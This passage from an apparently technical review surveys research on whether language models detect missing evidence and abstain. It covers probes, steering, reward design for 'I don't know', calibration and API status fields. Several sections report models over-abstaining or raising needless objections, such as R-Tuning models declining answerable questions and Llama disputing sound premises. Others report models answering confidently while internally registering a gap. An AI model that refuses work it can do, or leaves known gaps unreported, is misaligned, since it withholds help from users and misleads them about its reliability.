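Across all ten models, balanced accuracy ranged from 51% to 62%, or up to 67% when the models also had relevant Wikipedia passages. GPT-4.1 flagged about 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions and 220 of the 425 clear ones, so 66% of its flags were right, compared with 57.5% if it had flagged every question. It also called 52% of the annotators' clarified rewrites ambiguous. Some of these flags may be reasonable, since the annotators judged clarity with access to the passages. Even so, the models detected ambiguity only weakly, so there was less detected ambiguity for them to leave unmentioned than the paper's title suggests.

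Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more than any other model, but it did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective but very rarely asked.

The models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may ask more. (The text names Claude 3.5 models, while one table lists Claude 4.5.) The judging task also used its own prompt, which defined ambiguity and instructed the model to look for it. A correct judgement there doesn't show that the model registered the ambiguity while answering.

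### Whether confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal confidence affects its choice to answer or abstain. They converted SimpleQA questions to four-option multiple choice and ran the experiment in four phases.

In the first phase, the models couldn't abstain, so the option to abstain couldn't influence their confidence. The researchers used separate questions to rescale the token probability of each chosen answer to match how often such answers were right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

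The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. A rise of 10 percentage points in the model's earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This effect was roughly ten times as strong as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

GPT-4o's choice of which questions to answer was still only weakly linked to its earlier confidence. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only 5.4 points more than when it had to answer everything. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest earlier confidence, its accuracy would have been about 94%, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve.

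Prediction doesn't establish cause, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's internal state. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, over 25 questions on which it was confident, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which it was not. The result, called a direction, is the pattern of changes in activations from low confidence to high. In activation steering, researchers add such a pattern, or its opposite, while the model processes a new question.

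Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each possible route. They attributed 67.1% to confidence moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

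Part of this result follows from the study's design. To choose the 50 questions, Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option (option 5). The direction may therefore partly encode "choose option 5". The main route in the mediation analysis is a shift in the same difference. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the difference was negative, which almost guaranteed a strong link between the difference and abstention.

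Steering also changed how often Gemma answered much more than how accurate its answers were. Between the two steering extremes, the answer rate rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In the fourth phase, researchers prompted the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o responded to this threshold about as strongly as to its own confidence, but its cutoff was badly placed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half of the time at a threshold of only 46%. This helps to reconcile the study with the finding by Wang and colleagues that decisions often contradict stated confidence, because a model can abstain more when it is less confident and still use the wrong cutoff.

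Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma hardly abstained under GPT-4o's prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. These choices make the contrast with Moon's small models, which largely ignored thresholds, less sharp than it looks.

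Every question in the study had a correct option, although the second-phase prompt warned that some might not have one. The experiment shows models using confidence in an answer, which is different from detecting missing evidence.

### Reading a missing fact from activations

To look for a signal of missing evidence, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations from answerable and unanswerable questions. They then check whether the probe can tell the two kinds apart on new questions. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, did this with six open models of up to 31 billion parameters. Their six datasets covered maths problems that lack a necessary number, passages that lack the answer, and questions that nobody can answer.

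On new questions from the same dataset, the probes' AUROC averaged between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. Probes trained on one of the two sets of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and probes trained on one of the two sets of passages scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the other. Transfer between different kinds of gap was less reliable. Probes trained on SelfAware, a set of questions without known answers, did little better than chance on one of the maths sets. This transfer improved in some models when the researchers removed the influence of wording, and they leave open whether models represent the two kinds of gap separately.

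A high score means little if word frequencies alone can predict the label, so Kamiński and colleagues also trained a classifier on them, without a language model. It scored 0.94 on SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and are worded differently. The passages from MuSiQue are a much better test because each question appears once with all the paragraphs it needs and once with a crucial paragraph swapped for a similar one that lacks the needed fact. The word classifier scored 0.48 on MuSiQue, no better than chance, while the probes scored at least 0.92.

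This is good evidence that activations carry information about a missing fact, but Kamiński and colleagues didn't test whether that information affects the answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva tested this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025). At many points in each model, they subtracted the average activations for passages containing the answer from those for passages without it, then kept the direction that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable". Adding enough of it made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them answer even when the passage was insufficient.

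Without steering, the direction sorted passages with an F1 between 75.9% and 96.4%. On datasets it hadn't come from, its recall fell by 7.4 points on average, compared with 30.2 points for a trained classifier. These results count against the possibility that, because of how the researchers chose it, the direction might control the word "unanswerable" without representing the missing fact. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that adjusting a few of a model's individual units could make it abstain on ambiguous questions, and that the opposite adjustment made it answer.

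### Knowing when a conversation has supplied enough

Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a maths, coding or writing task one detail at a time. They marked when the model had enough information, which gave them 1,661 labelled turns.

Probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. In three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and later layers, where they had worked best. They would have classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

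Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but so did a rule that used only how far the conversation had progressed. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a classifier based on the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. The activations contain the information, but a program that counts words can recover it about as well.

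The researchers then used the probe to trigger clarifying questions. Whenever it flagged a gap, a further prompt made the model ask one, and a simulated user supplied a missing detail. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Ask when the probe flags a gap | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
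| Ask whenever a gap really exists | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Ask as often as the probe, at random turns | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Restate all user messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe clearly helped Granite and Gemma, made Qwen worse, and gave Ministral no clear benefit. Its timing was far better than random. Perfect timing would have added at most 8 points, so most of the remaining problem is how the models use the replies. Qwen did worse with perfectly timed questions than with no intervention. Restating the user's messages, which needs no probe, beat the probe by about 14 points in both Qwen and Granite.

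On single questions, the probe raised the share of correct behaviour by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised it more. One reason is that a probe's threshold transfers less well to new kinds of question than its ranking does. In Qwen and Granite, probes trained on other kinds of question flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems, though only half of those problems lacked an answer. They flagged none of the questions about passages in SQuAD 2.0.

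### A "can't answer" circuit and familiar names

Probes show that information is present, while circuit tracing tries to follow how a model uses it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku made of connected features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning). One part of the circuit is active by default and leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions something familiar, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers.

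Claude answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but abstained when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. However, activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan wasn't enough to make Claude abstain.

This circuit is a good candidate for an internal signal of missing knowledge, but it seems to respond mainly to familiarity. Anthropic found that it can misfire when Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them could make Claude decline to answer.

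The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so other mechanisms may also contribute. If a system relied on familiarity when reading contracts, it could treat questions about a well-known supplier as safe to answer even though that supplier's folder was locked.

### False premises in real questions

A question may rest on a false premise even if every name in it is well known, so these questions test for a gap that familiarity can't reveal. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared probes with direct questioning on CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them assume something untrue. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions with false premises and 500 without.

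| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True), judged after answering | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), judged before answering | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking directly whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word frequencies alone, no language model | 0.59 |
| Trained probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

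Both ways of reading the activations did better than any of the models' self-reports. They also beat the word classifier, but by less than scores on older tests suggest. On SelfAware, Wagner's probes reached 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.87. When both kinds of question came from the same forum, much of the apparent signal disappeared.

The gap between activations and reports affected behaviour. By default, Llama 3.1 8B disputed none of 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. In one reply, it wrongly denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The instruction made the model object more often without improving its judgement about when to object.

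Wagner then gave the instruction only on the questions where the probe suggested a problem. Llama disputed fewer of the false premises (42%), but it also disputed only 14% of the sound questions, so the share of its challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. Half of these questions had a false premise. If only a quarter did, as in the full collection, that share would rise from 30% to 50%. A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. When Llama had the instruction on every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false premises.

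### Hidden awareness or surface cues

One reading of this evidence is that models register gaps but don't act on them. Du and Hu (2026) argue for this reading in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, using mathematical expressions that have no value and code that must produce an error. Across 11 models, a single direction in the activations separated impossible prompts from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939, before the models had written anything. The models still sometimes gave a number for an expression that has no value.

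Du and Hu derived this direction from the prompts alone, without selecting it for its effect on abstention, which avoids the main weakness of the steering experiments by Kumaran and Lavi. Steering models along this direction changed whether they treated a prompt as invalid. In the clearest cases, the effect was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with random directions. A second model helped label the replies, so some labels may be wrong.

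The direction was almost unrelated to the one that produces safety refusals: their average similarity was 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This supports treating abstention and refusal as separate, at least for impossible prompts. Du and Hu conclude that the models encode that a prompt is impossible but don't use that information to produce a suitable reply. If so, training might connect an existing signal to the output instead of creating one. But an impossible calculation contains everything needed to see that it is impossible, and Du and Hu warn against equating it with missing evidence.

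Probes may instead detect cues that tend to accompany a gap, such as the style of unanswerable questions, an unfamiliar name or an early turn in a conversation. The word classifiers support this reading for SelfAware and the conversations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. Some hallucinations use the same recall process as correct answers and produce largely overlapping activations, so standard detectors fail on them. The Karpathy answer may be an error of this type.

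Beating a word-count classifier, however, shows only that a probe uses more than vocabulary, and a sentence's meaning can reveal a false premise that its vocabulary doesn't. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a harder comparison, though for a different property, the capabilities that a request calls for. On 220 deliberately misleading requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time. Text classifiers reached about 62%, including one that used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as numbers. Surface cues therefore don't explain everything that probes find.

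Even a probe that detects meaning may find information the model never uses. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, traces this warning to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and a review by Belinkov (2022). A probe learns from labels the researchers supply, so it may combine pieces of information that the model never combines.

The dispute matters less to someone who only wants a warning that something may be missing. A probe that relies on a surface cue is still useful wherever the cue holds, and Wagner's probe made Llama's objections more selective regardless of what it was tracking. The dispute matters a great deal when the system moves to new material, because a cue learned from exam problems or forum questions may not indicate missing information in a supplier's contract. The probes that flagged nearly all maths problems and no passages illustrate this problem.

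The evidence that models register a gap is strongest when a missing fact makes a question unanswerable. The MuSiQue pairs rule out simple word cues as the explanation, and Lavi and colleagues showed that a related signal can control abstention. None of these experiments tests whether a model registers that a correct list, like the purchasing manager's, may be incomplete.

A suitable test could have two versions, both giving a model the same question, the same three readable folders and the same access error. A file index would list the locked folder as holding delivery records in one version and holiday photographs in the other. A probe would then have to detect whether the model had connected the error to the question. To control for the words "delivery" and "photographs", the researchers could add a second question, about who attended the company picnic, for which the photographs would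 be relevant instead of the delivery records.

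## Training experiments: which rewards produce honest signals, and do they carry over?

Models often have some internal sign that a fact is missing but don't mention it in their answers. Training can strengthen or break the link between that sign and what the model says, depending on which replies it rewards.

### How right-or-wrong rewards remove abstention

Developers train most reasoning models on problems with known answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes several replies to each question. Replies that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

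Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, and a model writes eight replies, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average score is 0.125, so training makes the errors and abstentions, which score below it, less likely. If no reply is right, all eight score 0 and training changes nothing. This reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely, and one lucky guess in the group is enough to do so. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, a right-or-wrong reward quickly drove Llama 3.1 8B's abstention to almost zero.

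Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the damage on unanswerable mathematics. They started with 40,307 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number or replacing a specific set of integers with "some positive integers". Every problem told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. (The paper calls this reply a refusal, although no policy forbids an answer.)

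Training on the original problems alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, from 30% to 8%. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, 10% unanswerable |
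|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstained on unanswerable questions* | | | | |
| UMWP | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| New problems altered by o3-mini | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| SelfAware (not mathematics) | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| *Right on answerable questions* | | | | |
| MATH-500 | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| OlympiadBench | 25% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy fell modestly when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and fell further as that share grew. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to abstain until the share reached 30%. Faulty training problems may explain some of the lost accuracy. When two of the authors checked a sample, they found that about 13% of o3-mini's attempts to make problems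 unanswerable had failed. Rewarding "I don't know" on a problem that still has an answer teaches a model to abstain too often.

The jump on SelfAware can't establish that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though Shi and colleagues take it as evidence that they did. The test used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a maths problem would have scored 100%. The training also rewarded only one fixed phrase, so the models gained nothing by naming the deleted number. Trinh and colleagues' training on HiL-Bench tasks comes closer to rewarding a gap report, because it gave points for asking about particular gaps. OpenAI's training on confessions also comes closer.

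### Teaching by example

An older method uses examples instead of rewards. *R-Tuning* (2023) finds the questions a model gets wrong, then trains the model on a dataset that gives "I don't know" as the answer to those questions. Early LLaMA models (3 to 13 billion parameters) trained this way were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than models trained to answer everything.

The main weakness is over-abstention. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of it to conflicting labels. A model might know the capital of one small country but not of another, so two nearly identical questions get opposite labels. Training it to decline the question it can't answer can make it decline the one it can. R-Tuning also labeled each question based on a single attempt, so a lucky guess or a slip could decide the label.

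Wei and colleagues compared their own method with a more careful version. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. Even so, the trained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 96.5% of MuSiQue questions without documents to consult, and the share it answered correctly fell from 7.9% to 1.4%.

### Three-way rewards

Wei and colleagues' own method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the group of eight replies described above, the average becomes −0.5, so the two abstentions now score above average and become more likely. In general, abstaining becomes more likely when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it has fewer. This is Chow's answer-or-abstain rule with a threshold of 0.5, where the model's chance of being right is estimated from its own attempts.

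*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) generalises the reward by setting the penalty for a wrong answer at λ points, which moves the threshold to λ/(1 + λ), as in RiskEval. A λ of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong training, and the paper suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. But training with one value of λ rewards only one threshold, and Moon's attempts to train a model to follow several had mixed results.

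The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without documents. The last two columns follow from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | | |
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
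| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| *Qwen2.5-7B* | | | | |
| None (prompt only) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

R-Tuning and the three-way reward made Llama abstain about equally often, but the three-way reward removed mostly wrong answers. R-Tuning removed about the same share of right answers as of wrong ones, so the answers that remained were no more reliable than before.

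A very high abstention rate isn't always a sign of collapse. With the three-way reward, Qwen still abstained on 91% of MuSiQue questions, but it could answer few of them anyway, and it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on all of them. R-Tuning did more damage overall. Averaged over all four sets, Qwen lost more than half of its right answers with R-Tuning, but less than a fifth with the three-way reward.

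GRPO could also keep a model stuck once it always abstains or never does. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. So if a model has stopped attempting a type of question, training won't lead it to try again, even if it could now answer some of them. Likewise, a model that never abstains in its samples can't learn that abstaining can earn a higher reward. Wei and colleagues' models avoided both extremes on average.

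### Rewarding calibrated confidence

RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues developed, has the model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

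*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets 0.

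This reward doesn't teach abstention. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know", so the model should always answer and leave the reader or the software to apply a confidence threshold. The reward also gives little incentive to improve a poor answer. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18.

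Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model's confidence had to reflect missing evidence to be calibrated. On new questions of the same kind, the model answered 62.1% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. After training that rewarded only correctness, it answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37.

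The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the figure, but the reward mattered more. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to write the same analysis lowered its error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Logarithmic scores and profitable abstention

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work in place of the Brier score. It gives log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the reported confidence. Honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, but an answer that is less likely to be right can have a higher expected reward. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report.

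| Chance of being right | Log score alone | Log score plus 1 point if right | Brier score alone (as a penalty) | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.61 | −0.31 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 60% | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.57 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

With the log score alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right expects −0.67 points if it gives its answer and states that confidence honestly. If it instead writes "I don't know" at confidence 0, it gets 0, because the grader marks the reply wrong, as the model predicted. The Brier score alone also favors withholding the answer. Adding a point for correctness fixes this completely for the Brier score, but with the log score an answer must still be about 65% likely to be right before it scores better than "I don't know". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier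 penalty never exceeding 1, while the log penalty has no limit.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, tested Rewarding Doubt, which trains only on a log score with a capped penalty. They trained five models on HotpotQA without documents. Mistral 7B went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on 34.5% of HotpotQA questions and 27.6% of questions in NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Its accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 42% to 19%.

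The problem wouldn't show up in calibration scores. Mistral's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.91, the highest of the five methods compared, partly because an abstention at confidence 0 counts as a perfectly predicted error. Yu and colleagues say only that the abstentions are "consistent with" the reward, and their other results support this caution. Llama 3.1 8B also learned to state a confidence of 0, which it did on 32.6% of HotpotQA questions, but it abstained on only 6.9%. On most of the questions where it stated 0, it still gave an answer, even though it rated that answer as certainly wrong.

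### Two signals behind trained confidence

Improved confidence estimates don't show what a model has learned to track. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

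The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave the correct option. They compared this with its consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, whether right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log of the number of options).

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so consistency is 0 when the model favours no option and 1 when it puts all the probability on one. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

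Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 for a probe on the final layer. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the first figure is based on the confidence the models stated and the second on the probe's output.

Whether trained confidence tracked consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the type of question. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence matched accuracy well on questions the model reliably got right, but was far too high on many that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

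Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic, multiplication by a single digit, was similar to topics in the training set, whereas ophthalmology and philosophy were new subjects. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency.

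Models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't extend to the test topics. Moving the probe to the middle of the network preserved the link with consistency and largely removed accuracy's advantage on arithmetic. The consistency signal therefore doesn't come only from the final layer, where the model's option probabilities are easy to read.

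Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can inspect how concentrated its beliefs are on any question, but can learn how often it is right only from its record on similar questions. An outside observer could learn this from the same record, which fits the finding in *Generalized Correctness Models* that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does.

This explains why a trained model may still fail to flag an error that it makes confidently and repeatedly. A firm false belief produces the same concentrated probabilities as a firm true one, and the model could learn to distrust it only from experience with similar questions. The study covers small models choosing between fixed options without reasoning first, so larger models that can check their work may do better. But reasoning doesn't supply missing evidence. If folder 4 is locked every time the purchasing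 manager's system runs, the system could name Alder and Birch every time, and a confidence figure based on consistency would be high.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training that rewarded only correctness. AUROC rose from 0.54 before training to 0.68. The benefit carried over, but ECE was seven times as high as on questions like those used in training. The model could also give high confidence to two contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

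Better calibration sometimes came with lower accuracy. Before training one version of the model on mathematics, the researchers showed it 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. This version had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suspect that the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

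Yu and colleagues' tests of RLCR were less favourable. They trained the same five models with documents, as in the original method, then tested them without any. In all five, the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than a simple measure of agreement among 16 replies from the model without RLCR training. For Qwen3-32B, RLCR's average calibration error was 0.41, against 0.20 for the agreement measure. Removing the documents puts RLCR at a disadvantage, and the agreement measure needs many more replies per question. Still, a company could easily create the same mismatch by training a system with full access to its files and then using it where access is restricted.

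### Making wrong answers disagree

If confidence follows consistency, another approach is to train the model so that its consistency better indicates whether it is right. Yu and colleagues' own method gives the usual point for a right answer. It adds a bonus when a right reply agrees with other replies to the same question, or when a wrong reply disagrees with them. The system then groups 16 replies by meaning and measures confidence by how much they agree, so the model doesn't have to state a number.

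One example shows how right-or-wrong training can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. The model was asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, and the correct answer is Justice Harlan. The untrained Llama model gave several wrong names, and its agreement-based confidence was 35%. After right-or-wrong training, it answered George Carlin all 16 times, which raised its confidence to 100%. After training with the new reward, its wrong guesses fell into 11 different groups, and its confidence was 11%.

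Training on HotpotQA alone raised average AUROC over four sets of questions from 0.75 to 0.83 for Llama and from 0.79 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers removed the point for correctness and rewarded only the pattern of agreement, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training questions, because a model can earn that bonus by giving varied wrong answers.

The method requires 16 replies and 120 comparisons for each question, but when answers are short, a simple word-overlap test can replace the model that makes the comparisons.

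## Deployed systems: refusal and status fields, and how often systems use any signal

A model can learn to write "I don't know", but a program that receives the reply needs a field it can read. This matters most where AI output goes into a database or to another agent and nobody reads the text. The main interfaces of late 2026 record refusals and cut-off output, and some protocols include a way to request missing input. None has a standard code for an answer based on partial evidence.

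### What the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces record

Developers use a model through a programming interface (API), which returns the model's text and fields describing the response. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents the four reasons listed earlier for an incomplete response.

Two developer settings can keep evidence from the model without triggering any of those reasons. One caps the number of calls to built-in tools such as file search, and the system ignores any further attempts. The other lets the system shorten long conversations by dropping the oldest items, whereas by default it rejects an oversized request. A program that checks just the reason field wouldn't detect that the model had searched only three of five folders, or that it no longer had the first contract in the conversation.

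Some missing inputs have codes, but only error codes. OpenAI has codes for an image file the system can't find, an image it can't download and a timeout in a document store. These apply when the model fails to produce a response, so they can't accompany a partial answer.

OpenAI's API has a separate field for refusals. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents it as a way for programs to detect that a model has declined an unsafe request instead of filling in the developer's format. In a forum post, *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a developer asked for the field to cover other cases too, such as an image with nothing to extract, which would have extended it to abstention.

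A status field can also be wrong. In 2025, another forum post, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, reported that GPT-5 had hit a 200-token limit but the response was marked complete, with no reason attached. One report can't show how common the fault was or whether it still occurs.

Three of the seven stop reasons in Anthropic's interface mark output that may be unfinished: reaching the length limit, filling the context window (the most text a model can handle at once), and pausing after a set number of rounds of tool use (ten by default). Anthropic advises developers to add a notice to truncated text so readers know it is incomplete.

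A refusal usually comes with one of five policy categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output. In most cases they can retry on another Claude model, since harmless work can also trigger the safety classifiers. Discarding partial output makes sense after a policy refusal, but it would be a mistake if the purchasing manager's system had found two suppliers in breach before reaching a locked folder it couldn't open.

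Refusals are also easy to overlook. Anthropic warns that they arrive as successful responses, so monitoring based only on error rates will miss them.

### Protocols that can ask for missing input

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent give tasks to another. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists eight task states, plus one for an unknown state. Two of them, "input required" and "authentication required", pause a task until someone supplies what it needs.

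The manager's system could use "authentication required" for folders 4 and 5 if logging in would open them. But it would have to either pause the whole task or mark it completed, because A2A has no state for a task that is finished except for two folders. A status can carry a free-text message, which could hold a gap report, but software that read only the state would still treat the task as completed.

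A2A also has a "rejected" state for an agent that has decided it "can't or won't proceed". This single code covers both abstention and refusal, so the receiving agent can't tell whether to supply more information or give up unless the attached message explains.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Since the version of 28 July 2026, every result must state whether it is "complete" or "input required". Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the procedure, which would work like this for the manager:

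1. Her AI application asks a contracts tool for all breaches.
2. The tool returns "input required" with a question, such as which period to search.
3. The application puts the question to her and repeats the original request with her answer attached.
4. The tool returns the list.

If the user's reply leaves out something necessary, the tool should ask again instead of returning an error. But it may send only the kinds of request that the application supports, and there is no guarantee that anyone will respond.

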